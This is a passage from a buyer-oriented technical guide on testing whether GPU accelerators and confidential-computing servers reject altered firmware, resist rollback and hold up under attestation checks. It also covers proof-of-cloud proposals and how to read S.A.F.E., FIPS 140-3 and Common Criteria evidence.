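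Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected but still treats such physical attacks as out of scope. AMD took the same position in its advisory, SecurityWeek reported. According to SC Media, neither company intends to issue mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update could not change the affected part of the processor, so the researchers expect the weakness to last.

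No negative test in this section would catch a report forged in this way, because the signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the attacker chose the measurements. A buyer therefore has to consider who can physically reach the server. An owner with a locked data centre and vetted staff faces less risk than a customer who rents from an unknown operator. According to Chuang and colleagues, the attack is cheap enough for hobbyists, so even a small operator could afford it. A customer who rents from an unknown operator should not treat a valid report as protection against that operator.

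Chuang and colleagues suggest that users either require proof that the hardware is in a secure location or release secrets only to a list of individual processors known to be in one. The second defence suits an owner, who can add processor identities to the list of approved server and GPU pairs. A key taken from a machine not on the list would then be useless, but the list does not help if an attacker reaches a machine that is on it.

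### Proving which data centre holds a machine

An ordinary processor report identifies the processor and the software but not where the machine is. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use "Proof of Cloud" to mean cryptographic evidence that a machine belongs to a known provider, and they compare two proposals for it.

Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a server generates an identity when the provider installs it, and the provider signs a statement that this identity is part of its fleet. The processor includes the identity in its reports, and the verifier accepts a report only if its identity matches the one in the signed statement. This is fairly simple to adopt, but the endorsement gives no evidence about the state of the host's hypervisor.

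*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines the processor's report with one from the provider's TPM. The two reports contain overlapping measurements of how the virtual machine started. The verifier compares these measurements to detect when a valid processor report from one machine is paired with a valid TPM report from another. When a customer rents a whole server, the method also checks the hypervisor. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors.

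Rezabek and colleagues note that AMD's current reports lack the runtime measurements that their comparison needs. The method also fails when the provider runs an extra layer of software between the hypervisor and the virtual machine, because the measurements then cover different components. Both proposals concern the machine that contains the CPU, so a buyer still has to establish that the GPU is attached to that machine.

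A buyer who is offered either kind of proof can add negative tests for it. The verifier should refuse a machine if its endorsement is missing, expired or issued for a different machine. For Data Center Execution Assurance, the tester can combine reports from two servers, as in the GPU test.

Both proposals depend on the provider's records and physical security. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own customers. That is plausible for a large public cloud, but less so for a small operator or a dishonest employee. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach also point out that someone could remove an endorsed server from the data centre. The server would still pass until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. A customer should ask how long endorsements last and how quickly the provider withdraws them when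 a server leaves the data centre.

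## Testing that altered or unsigned firmware is rejected

The attestation tests depend on the chip running only firmware signed by its maker. An owner can check this by trying to load altered or unsigned firmware at every point where firmware can enter the chip. These tests need care because a mistake can leave an expensive accelerator unable to start.

### How an H100 starts

NVIDIA has not published a full specification of the H100's boot chain. Gu and colleagues reconstructed it from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer, the open-source driver and the company's patents:

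1. Some boards carry an external root of trust, a separate Microchip controller called the CEC1736. It checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the processor inside the GPU that boots first.
2. The FSP's boot ROM, which holds code that nobody can change, checks the same firmware again before the FSP runs it.
3. The driver in the confidential virtual machine places two firmware images in unprotected system memory, a loader and a main image. Both are for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the chip. The driver then sends the FSP a message with the loader's address, hash, public key and signature.
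4. The FSP copies the loader, checks its signature and lets it run.
5. The loader copies the main image into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.
6. The GSP starts the Secure Processor (SEC2), which decrypts and verifies incoming data.

The FSP's firmware runs before the driver does, so it has to be stored on the card, as the VBIOS is. An attacker who managed to change this stored firmware would have to do so only once, because the change would survive restarts. The GSP's images arrive with the driver at every start, so an attacker would have to tamper with them each time but would not need an update tool.

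Gu and colleagues could not trace the last step, which happens inside the chip. The driver's code also suggests that on Blackwell GPUs, SEC2 can start the GSP. A buyer should therefore ask NVIDIA for the boot order of the delivered model, including where each processor's firmware is stored and what checks it.

The FSP copies the loader before checking it. The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot* specification likewise has the boot ROM read both the key and the image into internal memory first. If the chip checked an image in memory that the host can write to, the host could swap the image after the check and before the chip ran it. Testing for such a swap requires precise timing, so a laboratory is better suited to do it than a buyer.

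### Why the chip should check signatures twice

Under rule FW001 of Hummel's S.O.L.I.D. requirements, makers must sign all production firmware. The device must verify the signature before applying an update and again before executing the firmware. Only the unchangeable first stage is exempt.

A check at update time cannot stop an attacker who bypasses the update process. The Open Compute Project's *Common Security Threats v1.0* (2020) gives the example of someone who clips a device onto the flash memory chip and replaces the firmware directly. A bug in the update software could have the same effect. In both cases, the check at start-up can still stop the altered code.

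Checking signatures only at start-up would keep altered code from running, but a bad image could already have overwritten the good one. An attacker could then disable a whole fleet of accelerators without passing a signature check. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193) therefore call for verification before the device finishes writing an update to permanent storage. The device can check the image in working memory before writing it, or write it to a spare area of flash and switch to that area only after the check passes.

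A working update check can hide a missing start-up check, because it stops the altered image from reaching storage. To test the start-up check alone, a laboratory can write an altered image straight to the flash chip with a hardware programmer. This may damage the card or void its warranty, so a buyer who wants the test should set aside one card for it or ask the maker for its own results. The GSP's images are easier to test because the driver doesn't install them on the device, so they are checked only at loading.

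### Preparing the eight images

| Image | What it tests | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Current genuine | The route works (control) | Maker |
| One bit changed | The signature covers the contents | Buyer, with a file editor |
| Signature removed | The chip insists on a signature | Buyer, with a description of the format |
| Signed with the buyer's key | The chip checks whose key it is | Buyer, with a description of the format |
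| Genuine for another model | The chip checks that the image is meant for it | Maker |
| Genuine but older | Rollback protection | Maker, or an archived copy |
| Altered header | The signature covers the version number, sizes and list of contents | Buyer, with a description of the format |
| Truncated | The chip handles a damaged file safely | Buyer |

Changing one bit tests only whether the signature covers the part of the image that contains that bit. If the signature fails to cover 1 per cent of an image, one change in a random place has a 99 per cent chance of missing the gap, and a tester would need 299 such changes for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). Changing one bit in each region is much quicker, but it requires the maker's map of the regions, which should also show which ones the signature leaves out. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) lists six regions, one of them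 unsigned, in one firmware image for a Supermicro management controller.

The image signed with the buyer's key tests whether the chip checks whose key was used. Firmware often comes with the public key needed to check it, as the loader does on the H100. A chip that only checked the signature against the enclosed key would accept firmware from anyone who signed it and enclosed their own key. In the Open Compute Project's design, the chip first hashes the enclosed key and compares the result with a hash stored permanently in its fuses. The tester should therefore sign the image correctly and enclose the matching public key, so that the untrusted key is the only reason for the chip to reject it.

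Some devices let customers install their own keys. The chip should reject a customer-signed image until the customer's key is installed, and may accept it afterwards. If a device requires signatures from both the maker and the customer, the tester should also check that it rejects images with only one of the two.

The version number is the most useful header field to alter. If the chip accepts an old image after the tester raises its version number, an attacker could bypass rollback protection the same way.

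The maker can also supply images that a buyer cannot produce, such as one signed with a revoked key or a development-only key. The latter image is worth requesting because, according to Ivanov, some Supermicro boards used test keys to validate parts of the firmware at start-up.

### The 24 trials

The tester offers each image through the host's update tool, through the management controller and through the driver.

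| Image | Host tool | Management controller | Driver loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current genuine | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| One bit changed | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Signature removed | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Signed with the buyer's key | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Genuine for another model | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse; does not apply if the models share an image |
| Genuine but older | Refuse if below the agreed minimum | Refuse if below the agreed minimum | Does not apply if the maker still supports the older driver |
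| Altered header | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Truncated | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The plan requires at most three control runs and 21 negative tests. If the management controller cannot update the accelerator's firmware, its eight trials do not apply, but the supplier should confirm this in writing. Other makers' chips may keep all their firmware on the card, in which case the driver column would not apply.

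The older image is a special case in the driver column. A maker may support several driver releases at once, and the chip then has to accept the firmware that comes with each, so the buyer's attestation policy has to reject the versions that the contract excludes.

The simplest way to test driver loading is to replace the firmware file inside the virtual machine and reload the driver. Altering the copy in shared memory from the host is closer to a real attack, because the host is the attacker in this test. On the H100, the driver sends the loader's signature in its message to the FSP, so the tester has to modify the driver to remove the signature. Cloud customers normally cannot use the other two routes. A customer with administrator rights in the virtual machine might be able to run the tests in the driver column, with the provider's permission.

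The control runs can also give misleading results. If the current version is already installed, an update tool may skip the write and report success. The tester should either force the tool to write the image or start from another permitted version, and then confirm in the log that the write took place.

### What counts as a pass

A negative test passes if four things are true:

- The chip refuses the image.
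- The measurements after a full restart match those from before the test.
- A log records the refusal and the reason for it.
- The accelerator still runs an ordinary workload.

An error message alone meets none of these conditions, because the update tool may have rejected the file for its name, length or checksum. An attacker would write a tool without those checks, so the tester should ask the manufacturer for a way to switch them off, or for a simpler tool that passes any file to the chip.

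| Tool's message | After a full restart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Measurements unchanged; the chip's log shows a failed signature check | Pass, if the accelerator still works |
| Error | Measurements unchanged; no entry in the chip's log | Inconclusive, since the tool may have stopped the file |
| Error | Measurements changed | Fail |
| Success | Measurements unchanged | Inconclusive until the log shows where the image was stopped |
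| Success | Measurements changed | Fail |
| Any | Accelerator does not start | Fail |

If a tool reports success but the measurements are unchanged, the cause may be harmless, since some tools may report success as soon as they have sent the file. But the chip may instead have stored the bad image, rejected it at start-up and reverted to a backup copy. In that case the start-up check worked but the update check did not, so the device fails FW001.

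The restart matters because many devices store an update but don't start using it until they are reset. Hummel's rule FW004 allows firmware updates only before start-up is complete, so on a device that follows it, the tester can't know the outcome until the device has started again.

The attestation test covers how the verifier compares measurements. The tester should also check that the GPU's attestation certificate hasn't changed, because the attestation key depends partly on the firmware. A refused GSP image leaves the GPU without its management firmware, so the GPU may be unable to produce a report. The tester therefore restores the genuine image and resets the GPU before comparing the measurements.

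The contract has to state the logging condition because NIST's guidelines use "shall" for signature checks but only "should" for logging, so a supplier could argue that logging is optional. On Blackwell GPUs, the tester can look for the entry in the logs that NVIDIA's administration tool downloads from the processor that boots first.

### Protection, detection and recovery

NIST's guidelines cover all the firmware in a computer, explicitly including the GPU's. They divide firmware security into protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting changes that happen anyway, and recovering from them. This summary follows the 2017 draft, but a contract should quote the final version, which NIST released in May 2018.

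| Part | What the draft requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Only a signed update can change the firmware, unless an authorised person is physically present | Host-tool and management-controller trials |
| Detection | The device verifies its firmware before running it and can start a recovery | Write an altered image directly to the flash chip |
| Recovery | Corrupting the main image does not by itself make the firmware unrecoverable | Force a recovery, then check the version and measurements |

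A device may implement only one or two of the three parts, so "follows SP 800-193" is too vague for a contract. The buyer should ask which parts the accelerator supports and whether it depends on another component for any of them.

A device may make an exception for physical presence and accept an unsigned image from someone who operates a switch or jumper on the board. NIST warns that a rogue administrator could misuse this feature. The buyer should ask whether the card has it and find out how many people can reach the switch or jumper.

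### Reducing the risk of disabling a device

The tester should try the recovery procedure first, while the accelerator is still working. If recovery fails with a genuine image, there is no reason to expect it to work after a bad one. S.O.L.I.D. requires recovery without physical access, but the tester should still have the card within reach.

The driver column is the safest place to start because those tests don't change the firmware stored on the card. Resetting the GPU and loading the genuine image should restore normal operation. The host tool and the management controller come next, one image at a time, with a reliable power supply and a full set of measurements after each trial. The truncated image and the one for another model should come last because the chip may be unable to start if it wrongly accepts either.

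One card is enough for the first round. If the chip accepts any bad image, the tester should stop, save the logs and contact the supplier before trying another image. NIST points out that a recovery can overwrite evidence of an attack. It can also overwrite evidence of a failed test, so the tester should copy the stored firmware before restoring it, where the device allows it.

If the device crashes during the truncated-image trial, the buyer should report the crash to the maker as a possible security flaw, even if the measurements haven't changed. The device has to read at least part of a file before it can check the signature, so an unsigned file can trigger a bug in the reading code. NVIDIA's security researchers found two such bugs in Supermicro management controllers. According to Ivanov, an attacker with administrator access could use them to run code on the controller by uploading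 a specially made image.

The contract should state who pays if a supplier-approved test leaves a card unusable. The buyer has a good argument, based on S.O.L.I.D.'s recovery rule, FW005, that the supplier should pay.

### Rollback

A signature check alone will accept an older signed image, so the chip also needs a record of the oldest version it may run. In one method that the Open Compute Project describes, the signed firmware contains a security version number and the chip keeps a counter in write-once memory. When a newer version starts successfully, the chip permanently raises the counter and then refuses any firmware with a lower number.

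The tester has to plan the order of installations, because installing a new version, even briefly, may rule out a return to the delivered one. It can also make the backup copy unusable if that copy is now older than the minimum allowed version, so the maker's update process should update the backup too. After an update, the tester should force a recovery, confirm that the accelerator starts and check which version it runs. The Open Compute Project allows separate rollback rules for recovery firmware, so an old backup could bring back a flaw that the update had fixed.

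The standards differ on who may install an old version. NIST's draft requires the device to be able to stop unauthorised rollback to a version with a security weakness. It allows authorised rollback, because an administrator may need to undo a faulty update. S.O.L.I.D.'s FW003 has no such exception. In these tests the attacker is the host's administrator, who would normally be authorised to approve a rollback. A device could therefore meet NIST's draft and still let this attacker install a vulnerable version, so the contract should use FW003.

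On Hopper GPUs, this test can show whether NVIDIA's limit on rollback is technical or only a support policy. The tester installs firmware 1.8.0, then tries to install 1.7.1. If the chip accepts the older version, the GPU fails FW003. The buyer should get NVIDIA's advice on recovery before trying this.

Makers may also use a security version number that is separate from the ordinary version number. Two releases with the same security number can then replace each other, which is reasonable if neither has a flaw that the other fixes. The contract should name the oldest acceptable release, and the tester should try to install the release just before it.

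### Checks that existed but did not work

Some products have shipped with signature checks that an attacker could bypass. In February 2025, AMD disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-56161), found by Google researchers, in how its server processors check microcode, the low-level instructions that a processor loads at start-up. The check used a message authentication function where it needed a secure hash. As a result, an administrator could load malicious microcode and defeat SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for confidential virtual machines. An accelerator used in such a machine also depends on that protection.

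Supermicro's flaws were in the firmware check for its management controllers. According to Ivanov, the uploaded image contained the list of regions for the controller to verify. An attacker could change the firmware, keep a copy of the original data elsewhere in the file and point the list to the copy. The controller would then verify the copy and install the altered code. Ivanov's team at the security company Binarly bypassed Supermicro's fix and found a similar flaw on another board, where the altered code ran after a restart because the start-up check covered only the first program to load.

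Supermicro fixed that flaw too, but Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (January 2026) describes a way around the new fix. The same board also accepted older firmware versions.

None of these flaws was in an accelerator, so the 24 trials would have missed them all. The table shows what would have happened if the buyer had repeated the trials on the processor's microcode and the controller's own firmware.

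| Flaw | Would the trials have caught it? |
|---|---|
| AMD's weak signature check | No; the check would probably have refused all the crude forgeries |
| Supermicro's list of regions | Only an altered-header trial that redirected the list to a copy; a random change would probably have been refused |
| Supermicro's incomplete start-up check | No; this needed an altered image written directly to flash, or a successful bypass of the update check |
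| Supermicro's acceptance of old versions | Yes, the older image sent through the management controller |

So the rollback trial is the only ordinary trial that would have found a problem. The others catch missing checks and gross errors, which are worth ruling out, but passing them is little evidence that the device would resist an attacker who has studied the code. A buyer who wants a better chance of finding a flaw can ask a specialist to design the altered header for the delivered product.

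For flaws that are already public, checking versions works better than offering bad images. AMD lists the minimum microcode version for each affected processor and states that a confidential virtual machine can confirm the fix through its attestation report. The buyer should include that minimum in the processor's attestation policy. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that an operating-system update is not a complete fix and that the server's maker has to supply a new BIOS. Rollback is also a concern, since Binarly (2025) points out a documented way to return microcode to an earlier version.

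This approach is limited by the timing of disclosure. AMD released its first fixes to server makers in December 2024, about seven weeks before the public bulletin, and added its newest generation of processors to the list in April 2025. A buyer who tested a server in January 2025 had no public list to check it against.

Some firmware flaws cannot be fixed. In its May 2026 bulletin on graphics products and accelerators, AMD (2026) lists a flaw in the unchangeable first-stage firmware of its Instinct MI300 series, with no fix planned. AMD rates the flaw as minor and states that the firmware holds no GPU data. The bulletin lists no signature-check flaw for Instinct accelerators, but it describes a weakness in the older MI210 and MI250 that could let an attacker change how video firmware runs after the chip wakes from a power-saving state. A signature check at loading would not detect that change.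 Buyers should ask every maker for the known flaws in code that it cannot update.

### Key length and post-quantum signatures

Supermicro's controllers used 4,096-bit RSA keys, which are long by current standards, and the attackers did not need to break them. A weak key would also defeat a sound signature check, because anyone who can work out the maker's private key can sign firmware that passes every trial in the matrix.

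RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number. In September 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a challenge number of 862 bits. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that a key of this size gives 74 bits of security. NIST's draft guidelines require at least 112 bits for firmware signatures. Each extra bit of security doubles the attacker's work, so a key at NIST's minimum would take about 275 billion (2^38) times as much work to factor as RSA-260.

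A 1,024-bit RSA key is usually rated at about 80 bits of security, well below NIST's minimum. Schneier (2026) describes research in which an attacker forged 1,024-bit RSA signatures without factoring the key. The attack took 1,380 core-years and works only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting that real systems normally add. A buyer should reject any accelerator that relies on 1,024-bit keys to check its firmware. The Open Compute Project's minimum of 3,072 bits for RSA, or 384 bits for the elliptic-curve method ECDSA, is a better basis for a contract.

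Neither RSA nor ECDSA would withstand a large quantum computer. CyberScoop reports that the US government plans to formally deprecate RSA by 2030, when an accelerator delivered now may still be in use. FW001 therefore requires a post-quantum signature. The Open Compute Project's older secure-boot specification recommends RSA and ECDSA, so a contract that cites both documents should state which takes precedence.

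The newer algorithms have been tested for less time. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) notes that no deployed system was affected. In December 2026, after new results on lattice cryptography, NIST stated that it remained confident in its standards, which include the lattice-based signature method ML-DSA. A buyer can reasonably require an algorithm from a finished standard rather than one that is still a candidate.

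Replacing the signature algorithm later may be impossible, because the boot ROM code that checks the first signature is fixed in the chip. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) surveys ways to make algorithms replaceable, including in hardware and firmware. The Open Compute Project recommends spare key slots, which let the maker change its key but not necessarily the algorithm. Before ordering, the buyer should ask which algorithms the boot ROM can verify, because a post-quantum signature doesn't protect the first step if only later firmware checks it.

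Some devices may require both a conventional and a post-quantum signature during the transition. For these, the tester should add an image with a valid conventional signature and no post-quantum one. If the chip accepts it, an attacker who could break RSA could get forged firmware accepted by leaving out the post-quantum signature.

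## What outside reviews and certificates can replace

A buyer can try to load altered firmware onto an accelerator and see whether the chip rejects it, but normally cannot read the code that checks the firmware. Some weaknesses can be found only by reading that code, and others only in a hardware laboratory or at the factory. To find these, the buyer depends on the maker or on an outside reviewer to whom the maker has given access.

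### Questions a buyer cannot answer from outside

| Question | Why the buyer's own tests are not enough | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the firmware contain exploitable mistakes, built-in passwords or leftover debugging functions? | One specially made input may be the only trigger | A reviewer with the source code |
| Could anyone have copied the chip's private key at the factory? | A copied key produces valid signatures | The maker, or an auditor with access to the factory |
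| Does the maker protect the key that signs its firmware? | Malicious firmware signed with a stolen key would pass every signature check | The maker, or an auditor |
| Can an electrical fault make the chip skip a security check? | The test needs special equipment and may destroy the chip | A hardware laboratory |
| Do power use or timing reveal the chip's keys? | The test needs precise measurements and knowledge of the design | A hardware laboratory |

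Key handling at the factory matters most for attestation. Someone who copied a chip's key during production could sign false reports on any computer. TEE.fail demonstrated this kind of forgery with keys taken from Intel processors.

Fault injection can bypass the firmware signature check. The attacker briefly disturbs the chip while it checks the signature, for example with a voltage drop or an electromagnetic pulse. If the timing is right, the processor skips the instruction that would have rejected the firmware image.

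Debugging hardware can also contain hidden flaws. AMD's May 2026 bulletin on graphics products and accelerators describes weak access control between a debugging port and the chip's internal connections, which could let someone with physical access read or overwrite debugging registers. A buyer would be unlikely to find such a flaw without the maker's design documents.

### How a S.A.F.E. review works

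The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (S.A.F.E., 2023) describes how an independent company reviews a device's firmware and hardware for everyone who buys it. Bryankel (2023), writing for Microsoft in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, explains that cloud companies had commissioned such audits before, but the results typically reached only the company that asked for them. Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project to create a review whose results anyone can read.

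The maker chooses a reviewer from an approved list, and the two agree on what the review will cover. After the review, the maker fixes what it can, and the reviewer checks the fixes and writes the final reports. A large customer can also ask the maker for a review.

Reviewers see much more than buyers do. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), a guide from the security company NCC Group, lists internal design documents, circuit diagrams, board layouts and access to the maker's engineers. Keysight, another approved reviewer, typically also receives the source code, the build files and the maker's threat model. If the review includes physical testing, Keysight receives sample devices with debugging access. A reviewer who gets too little information can refuse to issue the public report.

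The framework defines three scopes, each of which builds on the one before:

| Scope | What the reviewer examines | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 1: code and architecture | Source code of the boot ROM and updatable firmware, including signature checks, memory errors, built-in secrets, debugging access and the SPDM code | Firmware signatures; the device's part in attestation |
| 2: trust boundaries | Separation between protected and unprotected parts, attestation across them, and encrypted links such as IDE and TDISP | Isolation, data in transit, attestation |
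| 3: physical attacks | Protection against fault injection and side channels | All three claims, against an attacker who has the hardware |

A Scope 1 report is therefore weak evidence of isolation, so a buyer who needs confidential mode should ask for Scope 2. In one Scope 2 review, Kondziela and colleagues found unclear boundaries between a device's main system and its new protected environment, which could have allowed attacks from one on the other.

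Different parts of one chip can have reviews at different scopes. The Open Compute Project gives the example of a processor with a Scope 3 review of its root of trust and a Scope 2 review of its application cores. The buyer should check which part of the accelerator each report covers.

"Scope 3" also doesn't guarantee that anyone attacked a real chip. IOActive, a security company that helped to write the scheme's rules for reviewers, recommends examining the chip's design code and carrying out fault injection and side-channel measurements. But Keysight states that physical testing is not required by default, and that reviewers can assess the protections through design review and, where appropriate, simulation. A protection that looks sound in the design can still fail on the physical chip. Kondziela and colleagues recently used fault injection to try to bypass the start-up firmware checks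 on a device's main chip, and showed within a short time that such attacks were plausible.

The scheme's committee approves reviewers mainly on the quality of their sample reports, first for a one-year trial and then for one to three years at a time. To keep reviewers independent, the scheme bars a device's maker from controlling its reviewer and bars reviewers from being affiliated with firms that sell exploits. The committee can suspend a reviewer who loses control of a signing key or endorses firmware with built-in passwords. These rules reduce conflicts of interest but do not remove them, because the maker still chooses the reviewer.

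### What becomes public, and what "approved" means

Each review produces two reports. The detailed one goes to the maker, usually under a confidentiality agreement. It lists the person-days spent, the parts the reviewer could not cover, and the steps to reproduce each flaw. The short one is a signed, machine-readable file for publication. It summarises the scope, identifies the firmware by its hash, and lists each vulnerability with a brief description and a severity score.

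According to Kondziela and colleagues, nothing from a review, including the short report, becomes public unless the maker explicitly requests it. A missing report could therefore mean that nobody reviewed the device, that the review is unfinished, or that the maker did not like the result.

A published report may also be incomplete. Bryankel calls the short reports "unredacted", but the framework lets a maker leave out a flaw that needs a long time to fix, typically for up to 90 days. The buyer should ask the maker whether it withheld any findings, and should try to obtain the detailed report under a confidentiality agreement. The list of parts the reviewer could not cover may be more useful to the buyer than the list of flaws.

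S.A.F.E. has no pass or fail. Keysight expects to find flaws in every evaluation and does not treat them as a failure. The Open Compute Project still labels a device "S.A.F.E. approved" once the reviewer submits the report, and makers can use the label in marketing. The firmware company AMI, for example, calls it a "prominent distinction". A contract that says a device "must be S.A.F.E. approved" would therefore require only that a review took place.

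The S.O.L.I.D. requirements bring the scheme closer to a pass-or-fail result. According to Semiconductor Engineering, reviewers can now check a device against these requirements and, where it misses one, document whether it is still secure. A contract could require a Scope 2 report on the delivered firmware, with every applicable requirement addressed and no serious flaw left unfixed.

The contract also has to define "serious" carefully. Reviewers score software flaws with CVSS, where a higher number means a more severe flaw. Keysight explains that reviewers score hardware findings with a different method, based on the one for smart cards, because CVSS does not properly account for the equipment, skill and physical steps in an attack. On that kind of scale, a higher number normally means a harder attack. A limit written only in CVSS terms would therefore miss hardware findings, and the same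 number could not sensibly serve as the limit on both scales.

### Reading a short report line by line

AMD's Instinct MI300X shows how quickly a report can become outdated. According to Bryankel, AMD was one of the first companies to prototype a short public audit, which it did for the MI300X product line in October 2023. The table shows how a buyer of the same model today should check each part of such a report.

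| Line in the report | What to compare it with | What has changed for the MI300X since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware version and hash | The firmware on the delivered card | AMD issued new firmware releases in April and May 2026 |
| Scope | The criteria in the contract | AMD has disclosed flaws in the card's management controller and first-stage firmware, so the buyer should check whether the review covered both |
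| Open issues | The maker's later security bulletins | Three controller flaws became public in February 2025, one of them rated high |
| Date and signature | The reviewer's public key and approval | The report would be three years old |

The firmware check is the most likely to fail. AMD (2026) lists updated component versions in both release 25.06.05 and release 25.06.10, issued a month apart. The framework requires a review of every production version, though a reviewer can limit the work to what has changed. The buyer should therefore ask for every report up to the delivered version. If the reports stop in 2023, they are evidence of the basic design and the maker's practices at the time, but not of the firmware on the card.

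Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) states that the controller flaws could cause denial of service or data corruption. In one of them, special characters in a management command could crash the controller's software. The 2023 review's report is evidence about these flaws only if the review covered the controller. If it did, the report either lists the flaws or shows that an expert reviewer can miss them.

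Even an up-to-date report could not show that the MI300X isolates a tenant's data from the host unless the card itself has a feature that does so. Such a feature in the server's AMD processor alone would not be enough.

Checking the hash can be awkward because a short report may give the hash of a firmware file, while an attestation report contains measurements of what the chip loaded. Repacking the same code changes the file's hash, so the two values may differ even when the reviewer examined the code that is running. Keysight reports that S.A.F.E. is shifting its emphasis from file hashes to runtime measurements. A verifier could then look up each measurement in a list of reviewed firmware, much as Intel planned to demonstrate for server firmware in October 2023. Until a maker's short reports include runtime measurements, the buyer should ask for a signed statement that links each file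 hash to a measurement.

The buyer should also check the report's signature with a public key obtained from the reviewer. The scheme stores the reviewer's key in the same online folder as the report, so someone who replaced the report could replace the key too.

### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware, firmware or software within a defined boundary that performs encryption and holds keys. An accredited laboratory tests the module's algorithms, key handling and self-tests, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the results. If the module can load new firmware, the laboratory also tests how the module authenticates it.

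A certificate is good evidence that the module implements AES-GCM correctly, which buyers can hardly tell from the ciphertext. It does not show that the driver encrypts all the data it sends, so buyers still need the staging-buffer test. It is also weak evidence of isolation, because a chip could encrypt correctly and still let the host read its memory.

NVIDIA's H100 has FIPS certificate #5446 at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA obtain it. Level 2 requires that physical tampering leave evidence, such as a broken seal. Only Level 4, the highest, requires protection against fault injection. Corsec lists confidential computing among the H100's features but does not state whether the tests covered confidential mode. Buyers can check this in the security policy, a public document that accompanies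 each certificate and specifies the tested boundary and versions.

Those versions may be old. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, a copy of NIST's list of modules in laboratory testing, lists the H100 with the date 22 February 2024. The module was still under government review on 24 July 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). If both entries refer to the module that received the certificate, validation took more than 29 months. Meanwhile, NVIDIA raised the minimum H100 firmware version for confidential mode and restricted rollback to older releases. If the certificate names an older release, a buyer can't have both the certified firmware and a supported confidential mode. The contract should state which of the two takes priority.

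Newer accelerators have little outside certification so far. NIST's *IUT List* (2026) of modules in laboratory testing, updated on 28 November, displays 225 modules and names no data-centre GPU or TPU. It includes AWS modules for Nitro networking and storage hardware, but no Trainium chip. Listing is voluntary, so a product could be in testing without appearing there.

Similar names can mislead a buyer. NVIDIA's "Vera PSC Cryptographic Module" was under government review from 16 September 2026 until at least 6 November, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026). Its name suggests it belongs to the Vera processor, not the Rubin GPU in the same rack. Two AMD security coprocessors were also under review in July, but their code names, Granite Ridge and Phoenix2, refer to desktop and laptop processors. A supplier who offers "FIPS-validated NVIDIA hardware" or "an AMD security processor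 under FIPS review" should give the exact module and certificate number.

### Common Criteria and SPDM conformance

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The maker writes a security target, a document that states what the product protects and against whom, and a laboratory tests the version named there against it. Whether the certificate supports a claim about memory isolation, remote attestation or firmware signatures therefore depends on the security target. A buyer who reads only the certificate's assurance level learns how thorough the evaluation was, but not what it covered.

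A Common Criteria evaluation can also include visits to the sites where the maker develops and produces the chip, so it is one of the few outside sources of evidence on key handling at the factory. A S.A.F.E. review covers how the firmware generates and handles keys, but not who had access to the production line. Makers of smart cards and other security chips often obtain Common Criteria certificates, but such certificates seem to be rare or absent for data-centre accelerators. The buyer should therefore ask for the certificate and the security target before giving a claim of certification any weight.

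An SPDM conformance test checks only that a device's answers follow the protocol. A pass supports part of the attestation claim, since a verifier has to be able to interpret the device's answers. But a device could pass while returning correctly formatted measurements of firmware it isn't running. DMTF's public validator is also too old to show that a device meets S.O.L.I.D.'s SPDM requirement. A Scope 1 review is stronger evidence because the reviewer reads the code that produces the answers.

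| Evidence | What it tests | Version it applies to | Claims it supports | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.A.F.E. report | Code, design and, in some cases, physical resistance | Firmware hash in the report | Depends on the scope | AMD MI300X (2023 prototype) |
| FIPS 140-3 certificate | Encryption and key handling within a boundary | Versions on the certificate | Encrypted transfers; part of the firmware claim | NVIDIA H100, Level 2 |
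| Common Criteria certificate | The claims in the security target | Version on the certificate | Any that the target includes | None widely known |
| SPDM conformance log | Format and order of messages | Firmware in the log | Part of the attestation claim | Ask the maker |

### What Caliptra opens to inspection

Caliptra is a root of trust that chip makers can build into their products. Its hardware design and firmware are both open source. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, according to IOActive. S.O.L.I.D. names Caliptra as its preferred root of trust, and reviewers have assessed Caliptra under S.A.F.E.

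With Caliptra, outsiders do not have to reconstruct the start of the boot chain the way Gu and colleagues did for the H100. A buyer's own specialist can read the code that checks the first signature and see which algorithms it accepts. The published format also makes it easier for testers to prepare altered images, including forged headers that they would otherwise need the maker's help to create. If a researcher finds a flaw, every buyer can check whether their version contains it.

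Much of the accelerator stays closed. Caliptra measures firmware and attests to the measurements, but the maker's own firmware still sets up the firewall around protected memory and encrypts data on the link, and the public may have no access to its source code. Bryankel presents S.A.F.E. as the answer, because it lets a reviewer examine the closed code whose measurements Caliptra reports.

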